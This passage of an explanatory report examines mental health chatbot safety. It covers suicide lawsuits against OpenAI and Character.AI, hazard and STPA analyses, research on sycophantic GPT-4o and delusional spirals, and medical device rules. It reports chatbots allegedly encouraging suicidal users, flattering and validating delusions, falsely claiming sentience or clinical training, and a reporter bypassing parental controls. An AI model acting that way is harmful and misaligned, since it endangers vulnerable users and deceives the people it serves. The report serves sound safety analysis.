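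Character.AI said it was heartbroken and contested the suit. It said Sewell had edited some of the characters' replies, including the most explicit ones, and argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. She declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage and allowed product liability claims over the app's design. Judges assume the allegations are true when deciding whether a case can go ahead, so she made no finding about what had happened.

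The parties settled around the end of 2025, so there was no trial. On 12 October 2026, Character.AI announced that it had entered bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

### Two hazard log entries

The entries below give illustrative ratings on the NHS matrix for one alleged hazard from each case. Each likelihood is for the whole service over a year.

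| Field | ChatGPT | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Software detects repeated signs of suicidal intent, and the service responds as it did to the first | A character playing a partner or therapist treats a child's indirect statement of suicidal intent as part of the story |
| Causes | The tool scores messages one at a time; no rule says what a rising count should trigger; safeguards weaken as the conversation grows | The role calls for affection and continuity; the app accepts users from 13; developers test plain statements outside role play |
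| Hazardous situation | A person at rising risk keeps confiding in the chatbot, and nobody else learns of it | A child in crisis gets encouragement from a character they love or take for a clinician |
| Effect | Delay in reaching help; self-injury or death | Delay in reaching help; self-injury or death |
| Existing controls | Family, friends and clinicians, if the person tells them | Parents, if they know what the app offers |
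| Initial rating | Catastrophic, High, risk 5 | Catastrophic, High, risk 5 |
| Added controls | A running count across conversations; human review above a threshold; a new approach when referrals fail; an alert to a parent | No open-ended chat for under-18s; age checks; characters drop the role at any sign of risk; no character claims clinical training |
| Residual rating | Catastrophic, Low, risk 4 | Catastrophic, Very low, risk 3 |

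The consequence is Catastrophic because a service of this size could contribute to several deaths in a year. A Catastrophic consequence scores 4 on the matrix even when likelihood is Low, so an NHS organisation that rated ChatGPT this way could not release it. OpenAI could fairly object that hardly any product with hundreds of millions of users would pass.

The Character.AI entry reaches 3 only because its main control removes children from the hazard. The rating of "very low" is generous because it assumes that the age checks work.

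### What each control could prevent and cause

| Control | Harm it could prevent | Harm it could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the conversation | Further encouragement or dangerous information as safeguards weaken | A person with nobody else awake to talk to feels abandoned, or learns to hide suicidal thoughts |
| Referral to a crisis line | Delay in reaching someone with training | The user takes a repeated stock message as a dismissal and stops asking for help |
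| Human review | Nobody notices a rising pattern of flagged messages | Users who fear being watched stop disclosing; a false alarm brings unwanted intervention |
| Parental alerts | A child's isolation from a family who would help | An abusive or hostile parent learns what the child said; the child moves to a hidden account |
| Age checks | Children reach products that are unsafe for them | Teenagers lose their only source of support; adults must hand over identity documents |

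The Raines' lawyers want OpenAI to end conversations about self-harm, and point out that ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted lyrics. But a chatbot can refuse a request without closing the chat. It can withhold dangerous information and still ask direct questions and encourage the user to wake a parent. Such a refusal does a suicidal person very little harm, while closing the chat at four in the morning could do a great deal. OpenAI's instruction not to quit the conversation was therefore defensible in itself, although what ChatGPT allegedly told the Raines' son during it was indefensible.

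Professionals disagree about how chatbots should use crisis-line referrals. In September 2025 a group of clinicians urged OpenAI to have ChatGPT respond immediately to any suicidal statement with a crisis number and a reminder that it is not human. Mehrotra, who co-wrote a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, told Fortune (2025) that such replies mostly "put it right back on the person". A doctor can detain a patient in an emergency, but a chatbot can do nothing comparable. A referral is probably a good first response, but a poor one after it has been repeated many times.

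Human review is the usual way to escalate, and the usual objection is that there are too many conversations to review. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users. If one in 1,000 needed a ten-minute review each week (an invented rate), the 700,000 reviews would take about 2,900 full-time staff. That is a lot of people to hire and train, and many of them would read distressing material all day. But the Raines' lawyers put OpenAI's valuation at $300 billion, so the company would struggle to argue, as the British test would require, that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the deaths prevented.

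Parental alerts depend on how the parent responds, which the software can't predict. Adam's parents say they would have acted, but another teenager may be suicidal because of what happens at home. A safer design might let the child name a different adult in advance, though this would weaken the control for a child who names nobody.

### What the companies changed

Character.AI began with partial measures. In October 2024 it announced a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain phrases, and a notice after an hour of use. A more restrictive model for under-18s followed in December. In March 2025 it added a weekly email that told parents how long their child had spent on the app and with which characters, but not what they had discussed. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and introduce age checks.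 Lawsuits and political pressure must have influenced that decision, but Character.AI would have had less reason to give up its teenage users if it had trusted its earlier safeguards.

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and OpenAI says it alerts the parent if trained reviewers see signs of acute distress. The Raines' lawyers claimed that the controls send no alert when a child discusses suicide, which contradicts OpenAI's description. Their stronger criticisms were that parents have to find the controls and switch them on, and that a Washington Post reporter got around them within minutes. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating from behaviour which users were under 18, and in February it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

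The evidence that these changes work comes mainly from OpenAI. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 followed its rules in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version, and that reliability in long conversations was above 95%. OpenAI chose the conversations, wrote the rules and graded the replies. The tests measure only the replies, so they are evidence about P1, not P2, and can't show whether fewer people came to harm.

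A later case gives some reason for doubt. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had made all these changes. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and that in late March he asked it whether he should kill himself. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), they say it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. One unproven allegation can't show that the safeguards usually fail, but the case does expose a weakness in parental controls. Mathias's father said the family had never worried about ChatGPT, and parents who aren't worried have no reason to link accounts.

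### Who could have foreseen the harm, and who had a duty

In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blamed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to LexisNexis, which quotes the filing. If this was misuse, it was foreseeable, and hazard analysis covers foreseeable misuse. OpenAI's rules of February 2025 gave self-harm instructions as an example of harm that a model could cause by doing what a user asked. Garcia's lawsuit had also been public for nearly six months when Adam died. A competent reviewer at OpenAI could have listed the hazard in 2024, but would have needed tests to find out how much safeguards weaken over thousands of messages.

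Character.AI had an even weaker case for blaming misuse. It accepted users from 13 and offered them characters that played partners and therapists, so a lonely 14-year-old was an ordinary user. Keeping children out of open-ended role play would have addressed the hazard most directly, and the company did this 21 months after Sewell's death. In Adam's case, the missing control was one that would have changed ChatGPT's responses as the warning signs mounted.

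Neither company sold its chatbot for a medical purpose, so medical device law did not apply and neither had to keep a hazard log or report a death to a regulator. That left the general law of negligence and product liability, under which courts mostly act after someone has been harmed. If a chatbot is a product, it is subject to a well-developed and sometimes punitive body of law, according to teaching slides from George Mason University (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and the question was still open in December 2026. Some states have since passed laws that give chatbot makers specific duties.

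Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, which a federal judge returned to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). If the states win on that charge, they will have established a duty to describe the product truthfully, which a company could meet by advertising less.

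### Lawsuits as a source of safety evidence

Bereaved parents brought both harms to light. Adam's parents searched his devices after he died, and their lawyers say that ChatGPT's role would otherwise have stayed hidden. They found months of his messages, in order, with the replies, which no regulator had collected. The lawsuit also compared OpenAI's successive rules and led the company to disclose its count of more than 100 referrals. A safety analyst would want all of this information, some of which would normally be in the NHS's hazard log and safety case.

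In a later suit, filed in May 2026, Paul Hebert alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications in 2025, according to Tech Observer. A device maker would have to record and investigate each of those as a complaint. Fortune (2025) reported seven earlier suits, all filed on one day in November 2025. Four were over suicides, and the plaintiffs in all seven blamed the release of GPT-4o. That December, an estate sued over a man who killed his mother and himself, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). By December 2026, the coordinated proceeding in California included 33 cases.

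However, lawsuits are too slow to serve as surveillance. A device maker has to report a death to its regulator within days, whereas Garcia sued nearly eight months after her son died, and the Raines sued four and a half months after theirs did. On 3 February 2026, a judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 others against the family's wishes and paused all 12 cases. The pause also barred new motions over the release of evidence (San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026)). OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o ten days later, so any verdict will concern a model that ChatGPT no longer offers. Because Garcia settled, no jury will examine Character.AI's records of her son's chats. Bankruptcy also normally halts other claims against a company.

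Lawsuits also can't show how common the harm is. A death leads to a lawsuit only if the family finds the messages, suspects the chatbot and persuades a lawyer to take the case. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide never appear in these cases, and neither do those who deleted their chat history. Even a family that suspects the chatbot may struggle to find out what it wrote. The Habibs waited three months for information from the Lebanese investigators examining Mathias's devices, and then had to find lawyers in the United States.

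## Delusions that grow over long conversations with a chatbot

Some people come to harm over weeks of conversation in which almost any single reply would pass a safety check. A user suggests something unlikely, perhaps that they have found a gap in the laws of physics, and the chatbot replies that it sounds important. The user comes back the next night with more, and over time they become certain, sleep less, and see less of the friends who might have talked them out of it. In the lawsuits over Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, by contrast, the lawyers could quote particular replies that looked dangerous.

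In psychiatry, a delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. The press often calls delusions linked to chatbots "AI psychosis", but *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review on patients' use of chatbots, notes that this is not an established diagnosis. Researchers call the chatbot's contribution sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

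The best-documented product failure of this kind began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, and lasted about four days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company knew something was wrong by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

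OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write replies, scoring the replies with a set of reward signals, and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including one to memory, had each looked beneficial individually but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

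OpenAI also tested the combined version. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because people tend to like being agreed with.

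Afterwards OpenAI said it would let problems with a model's personality or reliability block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised sycophancy tests, early trials with volunteers, and announcements of even subtle updates. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had admitted that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over ...". Yet its list of changes did not include tests over long conversations, although it published some such tests that October.

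### What the transcripts show

Four days of an unusually flattering model can't explain conversations that lasted months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on these longer conversations. The team, based mainly at Stanford, collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of the participants came through a support group, and journalists referred others. The researchers used a language model to label the messages with 28 codes describing their content, then checked a sample of 560 messages by hand. The model's labels matched the human majority 77.9% of the time.

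Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Most of the chats with an identifiable model used GPT-4o, but GPT-5 also showed sycophancy and delusions.

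These percentages describe people who had already come to harm. The team left out transcripts with no sign of delusion and had no comparison group of ordinary users, so the study can't show how common such conversations are. It also can't show whether romantic messages prolong conversations or appear in conversations that would have been long without them.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people recruited in much the same way to ask who was influencing whom. In their model, each delusional message adds to a store of influence, *z*, which then fades exponentially. The model predicts the next message like this:

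log-odds that the message is delusional = baseline + the sum of β × *z* for each source of influence

Here β is the strength of the influence, and the half-life is the number of turns the influenced person or chatbot takes before the influence fades by half.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life (turns) |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |
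| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's own delusional messages affected its later messages for much longer, so once it had endorsed a theory, it tended to keep endorsing it. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's effect on itself was the largest of the four effects. It added 1.09 to the log-odds of another delusional message, roughly tripling the odds.

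The model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence of influence, but it rests only on one thing regularly preceding another. A third factor, such as a worsening illness or a topic that both sides keep returning to, could produce part of the same pattern.

### Experiments on simulated users

Researchers have used simulations because no ethics board should approve an experiment that assigns vulnerable people to a flattering chatbot. An early simulation, in *Technological folie à deux* (2025), used two copies of a small OpenAI model, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other playing the chatbot. Over ten turns, the suspicions expressed by each copy reinforced those expressed by the other.

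*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 810 conversations between nine chatbots and 30 kinds of simulated user. Each user combined a vulnerability, such as psychosis or depression, with an aim, such as getting a belief confirmed. Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. Some of that rise is unsurprising, because the simulated users were told to draw out a failure. Simulated users with the same aims but no vulnerability got safer replies.

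The researchers argue that ordinary support becomes harmful when it matches the mechanism of a person's illness. Reassurance is usually kind, but someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may come to need it hourly. They also ran an experiment on the conversations themselves, replacing the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one and letting the chat continue. Later replies were safer for at least five turns, although the average improvement was only about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. This shows that one chatbot reply affects later ones. It can't show that a real person's conviction would have softened. (One of the lead researchers works for Microsoft, which makes a competing chatbot, and another is a paid consultant to it.)

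Newer models are not consistently safer than older ones when tested on real conversations, and models can do worse when given more of the earlier conversation. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of these users and scored other models' replies. Among OpenAI's models, 32.3% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies contained delusional content, compared with 50.3% for the later GPT-4o and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. The study did not test memory features, which many real products have.

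### What doctors have recorded

Researchers at Aarhus University searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to the university's *New research*, they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, most often through delusions. That is fewer than one patient in 1,000, but a case counted only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. Some patients also used chatbots in ways that may have helped them, such as to understand their symptoms.

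In individual cases, the causes are hard to separate. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with total insomnia and delusions of grandeur, after three months and thousands of messages in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and a cold, and infections can cause confusion too. The doctors in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose psychosis had barely improved after six weeks of medication. By then he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

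Sleeplessness and withdrawal are also early signs of mania and psychosis, so heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of the illness, a cause of it, or both. There is fairly strong evidence that chatbots reinforce delusions within a conversation, but much weaker evidence that they make people ill who would otherwise have stayed well. Analysts can assess the hazard before the causal question is settled, because a hazard is only a potential source of harm.

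### Judging the whole conversation

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a team led by a psychiatry researcher at King's College London argues that most safety tests score the final reply in a conversation of one to five turns, whereas harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks (Morrin et al., 2026). Such tests can catch a chatbot that explains how to tie a noose, but they will miss the gradual process by which a user becomes certain of a delusion.

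Some researchers want testers to evaluate the whole dialogue and report when the chatbot first confirms a delusion, when it first intervenes, and whether it keeps intervening. They would still allow short tests if someone checks them against long, realistic conversations. They compare whole-dialogue testing with medical training, where examiners watch a trainee doctor through an entire interview with an actor.

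They also argue that transcripts alone are not enough to judge a user's state of mind. Two people can write the same sentence in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Researchers should therefore ask users how certain they feel of their belief after a conversation, whether they would consider evidence against it, how strongly they want to continue the conversation, and how they slept that night.

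The usual hazard log is poorly suited to this problem because each row tends to describe a single event, such as someone reading a bad reply. Here the hazardous situation builds up gradually, like exposure to factory noise, where no single minute causes deafness. The chance of harm (P2) may be much higher at the fiftieth agreeable reply than at the first, even if the two replies are identical.

A conversation that is becoming harmful is hard to recognize, because a novelist and a person losing touch with reality might both spend a month discussing a machine that becomes conscious. One participant in the Stanford transcript study began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Nobody has yet published a reliable way to identify the message at which such a change happens.

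### Looking for unsafe control instead of a faulty part

Analysts use traditional methods such as failure mode and effects analysis to identify how each component of a product could fail. These methods work well when a component breaks, but none broke in the GPT-4o update. The rating buttons recorded ratings, the training process rewarded responses people liked, and the model learned to produce them.

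System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) assumes that accidents happen when nothing keeps a system within safe limits, which can occur even when every part works. Engineers use it in aviation, rail and defence. Mylius (2025) sets out four steps in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. First, the analyst names the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. Second, the analyst maps who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller gets. Third, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe because it is missing, harmful in itself, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each unsafe action.

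In a hypothetical example, a user has a theory about a new source of energy and discusses it every night with a general-purpose chatbot that has a memory feature. The loss is a psychotic episode and its consequences. The dangerous state, or "hazardous situation" in ISO 14971 terms, is that the user's certainty keeps rising while their sleep and contact with other people decline.

| Controller | What it does | Feedback it gets | What the feedback leaves out |
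|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Trains, tests and updates the chatbot | Ratings, usage figures, test scores | Whether the user is well |
| Chatbot | Agrees, questions, suggests a break | The user's messages | Sleep and family worries, unless the user mentions them |
| Memory feature | Adds saved notes to each new conversation | Earlier conversations | Whether the notes are true |
| User | Writes, rates replies, deletes notes, stops | The chatbot's replies | Anyone else's opinion |

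The third step takes each control action in turn. Three are enough to show how it works.

| Control action | Missing | Harmful in itself | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot questions the theory | It praises every new version | It calls the user deluded, and the user hides later symptoms | It waits until the user has resigned from work | It gives up when the user objects |
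| Memory adds notes to a new conversation | The chatbot has no record that the user has stopped sleeping | A note presents the theory as an established discovery | A note brings the theory into a chat about dinner | The note remains after the user starts to doubt |
| Maker trains on users' ratings | Complaints about flattery have no effect | Training rewards agreement | The maker releases the update before testing the changes together | Old ratings shape later models after the fault is known |

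The fourth step combines these actions into a sequence. The user gives a thumbs-up to a reply that calls the theory promising. The memory feature saves a note that the user is developing a new source of energy, and the next night's conversation starts from that note. When the user mentions cancelling dinner with a sister to keep working, the chatbot praises the user's commitment. The maker sees high ratings and long sessions, which look like signs of a satisfied customer.

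A reviewer compiling a list of bad replies might find none to add from this sequence. STPA draws attention to the memory note because, without it, a new chat would clear the chatbot's earlier endorsements, which Mehta and colleagues found to be the strongest influence within conversations. OpenAI has said that memory sometimes worsens sycophancy, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The analysis also shows that the feedback the maker receives may look best when the user is most convinced, and that nobody in the system learns that the user has stopped sleeping.

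Each of these findings suggests a control. The memory feature could record the theory as something the user believes, or not record it at all. The maker could exclude ratings from long runs of conversation about a single unlikely idea. The chatbot could ask early on how the user is sleeping and who else has heard the theory. Turning memory off would have a limited effect, because users can still carry a chatbot's personality into new conversations, as one Stanford participant did by pasting in the same message each time.

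STPA takes time. In a pilot at Google that Mylius describes, two engineers spent five months part-time analyzing the reliability of a service. They found defects, and doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The work was worthwhile, but a small company with a wellbeing app may not have two engineers to spare, and a chatbot that changes every few weeks would need repeated analysis.

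The method also produces long lists of unsafe actions without estimating how likely each one is, so someone still has to rate them for the hazard log. It depends on the map, so an analyst who left out the memory feature would miss half of this example. The example also benefits from hindsight, because it was written when the Stanford transcripts were already available. A careful team using older methods could have added a row for repeated agreement. STPA makes that row harder to overlook, but the example doesn't prove that a reviewer in 2024 would have found that hazard.

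### Controls that act across a conversation

The crudest control is to limit the length of conversations. In 2023 Microsoft temporarily capped sessions with its Bing chatbot after it strayed from its intended tone in long ones. A cap limits how far the chatbot's earlier replies can shape its later ones, but it can also cut someone off in distress. Morrin and colleagues compare abrupt refusals to a therapist walking out of the room.

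*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a more careful design, in which a small model checks each new message against the conversation so far before the chatbot responds. A second model judges whether anything suspicious is a real danger or a figure of speech. If it confirms a risk, the chatbot gets clinical guidance on what to say next. In 662 simulated conversations that psychologists rated, the system caught 92% of the risky ones and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. With GPT-5, the estimated chance of a suitable response to risk rose from 62.9% to 88.5%.

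The researchers work for Sword Health, which developed the system, and they tested it for self-harm and violence, not delusions. Performance held up in longer conversations, but the category for the longest conversations began at only 19 turns. Delusions would be harder to detect because there may be no message that a psychologist would flag. A false alarm could also do harm, because a user who already feels watched may take a sudden change in the chatbot's tone as confirmation.

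For now, simpler measures may be more useful. Stanford University's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* recommends that chatbots clearly state that they are not sentient and do not form romantic or platonic relationships with users. Developers can test for both without having to judge whether a user is deluded. However, some adults who enjoy companion chatbots would lose something they value.

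### Who could have stopped the GPT-4o update

OpenAI could have foreseen the hazard, and partly did. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for its models already discouraged it. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the Danish study, had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. The company says it was not yet focusing primarily on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. That explains why nobody gave the hazard priority, but a hazard log is partly meant to prevent known problems from being neglected.

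OpenAI should have tested all the changes together for sycophancy, over long conversations as well as short ones, and stopped the release if they failed. As with Tessa's upgrade, a change to the product should have reopened the safety case. Even without the test, OpenAI could have delayed the launch by a few days, with very little harm to itself, when its own experts said that something felt wrong.

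Nobody outside OpenAI required it to do any of this. ChatGPT was not a medical device, and OpenAI set the rules for its own models, so it could release an update that broke those rules and then decide for itself what to change.

OpenAI found the fault within days, through user feedback and its own monitoring, because the flattery was blatant enough for people to notice in ordinary chats. In its account, OpenAI does not say whether anyone was harmed. The harm that develops over long conversations took much longer to find, and the evidence came from a support group, journalists and the notes of Danish psychiatrists. If a model had been only slightly too agreeable, users might never have complained enough for anyone to withdraw it.

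## Which mental health chatbots count as medical devices in the UK and the EU

In the incidents so far, nobody identified a rule that required the maker to do a hazard analysis. UK and EU medical device law has such a rule, but it applies only to makers whose products qualify as medical devices. They must assess the risks, gather evidence and monitor the product after release. The product's risk class determines whether anyone outside the company checks that work before launch.

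The MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* explains how a maker in the UK should work out both. The MHRA developed this guidance with NICE. The current version, 1.3, dates from July 2026 but changed only the wording of an example about software that records consultations, so the parts that matter for chatbots are from 2025 or earlier.

### The MHRA's two questions

Whether a product counts as a medical device depends first on whether it has a medical purpose. It must perform a clinical task, such as diagnosis, monitoring, treatment or prevention, for a mental health condition or for symptoms at a clinically relevant level. The MHRA's examples of treatment include digital cognitive behavioural therapy and "AI therapist". An app that tracks anxiety levels has a medical purpose, but one that tracks an athlete's mental performance does not, because it isn't monitoring a condition.

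A product can have a medical purpose even if its maker doesn't name a disorder. "Low mood" counts as a clinical target if the product's description implies that users could include people with depression. The MHRA considers the labelling, website, adverts and social media posts as well as the official statement of purpose. It treats use or recommendation within an NHS service as a sign of medical purpose. Another sign is that the app includes a standard depression questionnaire but lets people continue whatever they score. Asking typical users what they think the product is for, and monitoring how they use it, can also help check the stated purpose.

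The second question is whether the software has "sufficient functionality". Storing a diary entry, passing a message to a human coach and showing a fixed page count as low functionality, as does a sum that a typical user could check without a calculator. Interactive or personalised output counts as high functionality, as does any calculation that users can't easily check. AI processing counts as high however simple the task. In the MHRA's examples, signing up through an ordinary form is low functionality, but signing up through a generative chatbot is high. A product with a medical purpose and high functionality is likely to be a medical device.

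Every generative chatbot therefore passes the second question. Most scripted ones probably do too, because their replies depend on what the user writes, but a very simple one might not. For example, the MHRA rates an app as low functionality if it asks three basic questions and sends someone who slept badly to a module on sleep. For nearly all chatbots, then, whether they count as medical devices depends on their purpose.

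The chatbot Tessa would almost certainly have been a medical device in Britain, because its designers meant it to prevent eating disorders and prevention is a medical purpose. Cass would then have had to review the generative upgrade, update its risk assessment and decide whether the upgrade was a "significant change" under the device regulations.

### Four products

A maker might describe a generative chatbot as a companion for everyday stress and poor sleep, and say it is only for wellbeing and not for anyone with a diagnosable condition. The MHRA gives a very similar example, a sleep product limited to problems below the clinical level, and concludes that it has no medical purpose as long as nothing else about the product implies one. By the same reasoning, the chatbot is not a medical device. It would acquire a medical purpose if the maker added that better sleep can prevent depression,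 or offered it to reduce stress in people with epilepsy, even if the stress itself is ordinary.

If GPs start to regularly recommend the same chatbot to patients with moderate depression, the MHRA treats this as evidence of a medical purpose, even if the software hasn't changed. The maker can then either have the chatbot regulated as a device, or remove every hint of mental health conditions from its promotion and make sure that clinicians stop recommending it. The second option is hard because the maker has little control over what GPs tell their patients. The rule also gives makers some reason not to find out whether clinicians recommend their chatbots.

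A chatbot sold to treat depression is clearly a medical device because it uses AI to perform a clinical task for a named disorder.

The fourth product is a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. *Reaching the last mile?*, the November 2026 study of patient support chatbots, puts this kind outside EU device law because it has no intended medical purpose. Most chatbot users in the Mental Health UK poll named a general-purpose product, and the MHRA accepts monitoring of actual use as a way to check purpose. Under the guidance, this probably doesn't make ChatGPT a device, because the legal definition depends on what the maker intends, and evidence of use only helps to establish that intent. It would be much harder to decide whether ChatGPT is a device if an NHS service told its patients to use it for depression.

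Real products are harder to classify than these four. Numan, a digital healthcare provider, offers an AI health coach called Nu as a wellness tool and plans to add explanations of users' blood test results. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes how delegates from industry, medicine and regulation discussed Nu in February 2026. They thought it would approach the boundary of being a medical device once it began to interpret an individual's medical data or claimed to manage a condition. They also noticed that whether advice counts as medical can depend on who receives it. Walking 10,000 steps a day is lifestyle advice for most people but could be medical advice for a patient on obesity medication. A similar example in mental health might be keeping regular bedtimes, which is ordinary advice for most people and part of treatment for some people with bipolar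 disorder.

### Who checks the maker's work

Devices fall into four risk classes. The table gives the classes for software under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, as *Reaching the last mile?* summarises them.

| EU class | Software it covers | Review before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any medical software not in a higher class | None; the maker certifies the product itself |
| IIa | Software that informs clinical decisions or monitors processes in the body | A notified body carries out a limited review of the documents |
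| IIb | As above, where a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration | A wider review, including audits |
| III | As above, where a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm | A comprehensive review, including full audits |

A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU member state appoints to assess devices. The British equivalent is an approved body. The maker of a Class I device still has to prepare technical documentation, but it can rely on published literature for its evidence. From Class IIa upwards, the maker also needs clinical evidence and a quality management system, and the notified or approved body examines both.

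Great Britain still uses classification rules from a 1993 EU directive. Under these rules, software is mostly placed in Class IIa either because it controls or forms part of a device that delivers energy to the body, or because it allows "direct diagnosis", which includes giving clinicians decisive information about what is wrong with a patient. Nearly all other software is Class I. A chatbot that treats depression through conversation delivers no energy, so if it doesn't diagnose anything, it appears to belong in Class I. Its maker could then declare that it complies, register it with the MHRA and start selling it.

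Oddly, these rules require outside approval for a chatbot that tells a clinician which disorder a patient probably has, but may not require it for one that treats the same patient without a clinician. The MHRA workshop report acknowledges that the classification rules have historically focused on physical harm, which probably explains the difference.

EU law closes most of this gap with Rule 11. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in Class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a bad decision could do. The MHRA reads the rule as covering almost every mental health product that qualifies as a device, so nearly all of them are at least Class IIa in the EU. *Reaching the last mile?* places software that provides treatment automatically, without clinical oversight, in Class III, which could include therapy chatbots.

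Applied to the four products, the rules give roughly these results.

| Product | Medical device? | Class in Great Britain | Class under EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing chatbot with careful wording | No | None | None |
| The same chatbot, regularly recommended by NHS clinicians | Yes | I, unless it also diagnoses | At least IIa |
| Chatbot sold to treat depression | Yes | I, unless it also diagnoses | At least IIa |
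| General-purpose chatbot | Probably not | None | None |

In practice, fewer makers can rely on Class I than the table suggests. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules, and many app stores treat the UK as a single market. According to the MHRA, a maker that sells a device through one of those stores has to satisfy both sets of rules. A therapy app for phones would therefore need to be at least Class IIa. The maker of a chatbot offered only in Great Britain, through a website, could still self-certify.

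Limbic Access, a chatbot from the London company Limbic, has a diagnostic function and obtained a Class IIa certificate in 2023. NHS talking therapies services use it to take self-referrals. It asks people about their symptoms and gives the clinician an indication of the likely problem before the first assessment, which is close to the MHRA's example of a Class IIa product. A *Nature Medicine* study led by Limbic employees (Habicht et al., 2024) covered about 129,000 patients. It found that referrals rose by 15% at services that used the chatbot and by 6% at similar services that didn't.

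The study is fairly good evidence that the chatbot brings more people into treatment. It is much weaker evidence of safety, because it measured who sought help, not how often the chatbot missed someone in danger. A device maker's risk management file would be more informative about safety, but the maker does not have to publish it.

*Reaching the last mile?* found that, as of September 2024, none of 1,055 customised generative health chatbots had approval as a medical device in the EU, the United States or Australia. Of these, 59% were named or described as medical experts, such as doctors, therapists or nurses. The maker of a chatbot called "Therapist" would struggle to argue that it has no medical purpose. Some of these chatbots may therefore meet the definition of a medical device but be unregulated because nobody has enforced it.

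### How a safety feature can add regulation

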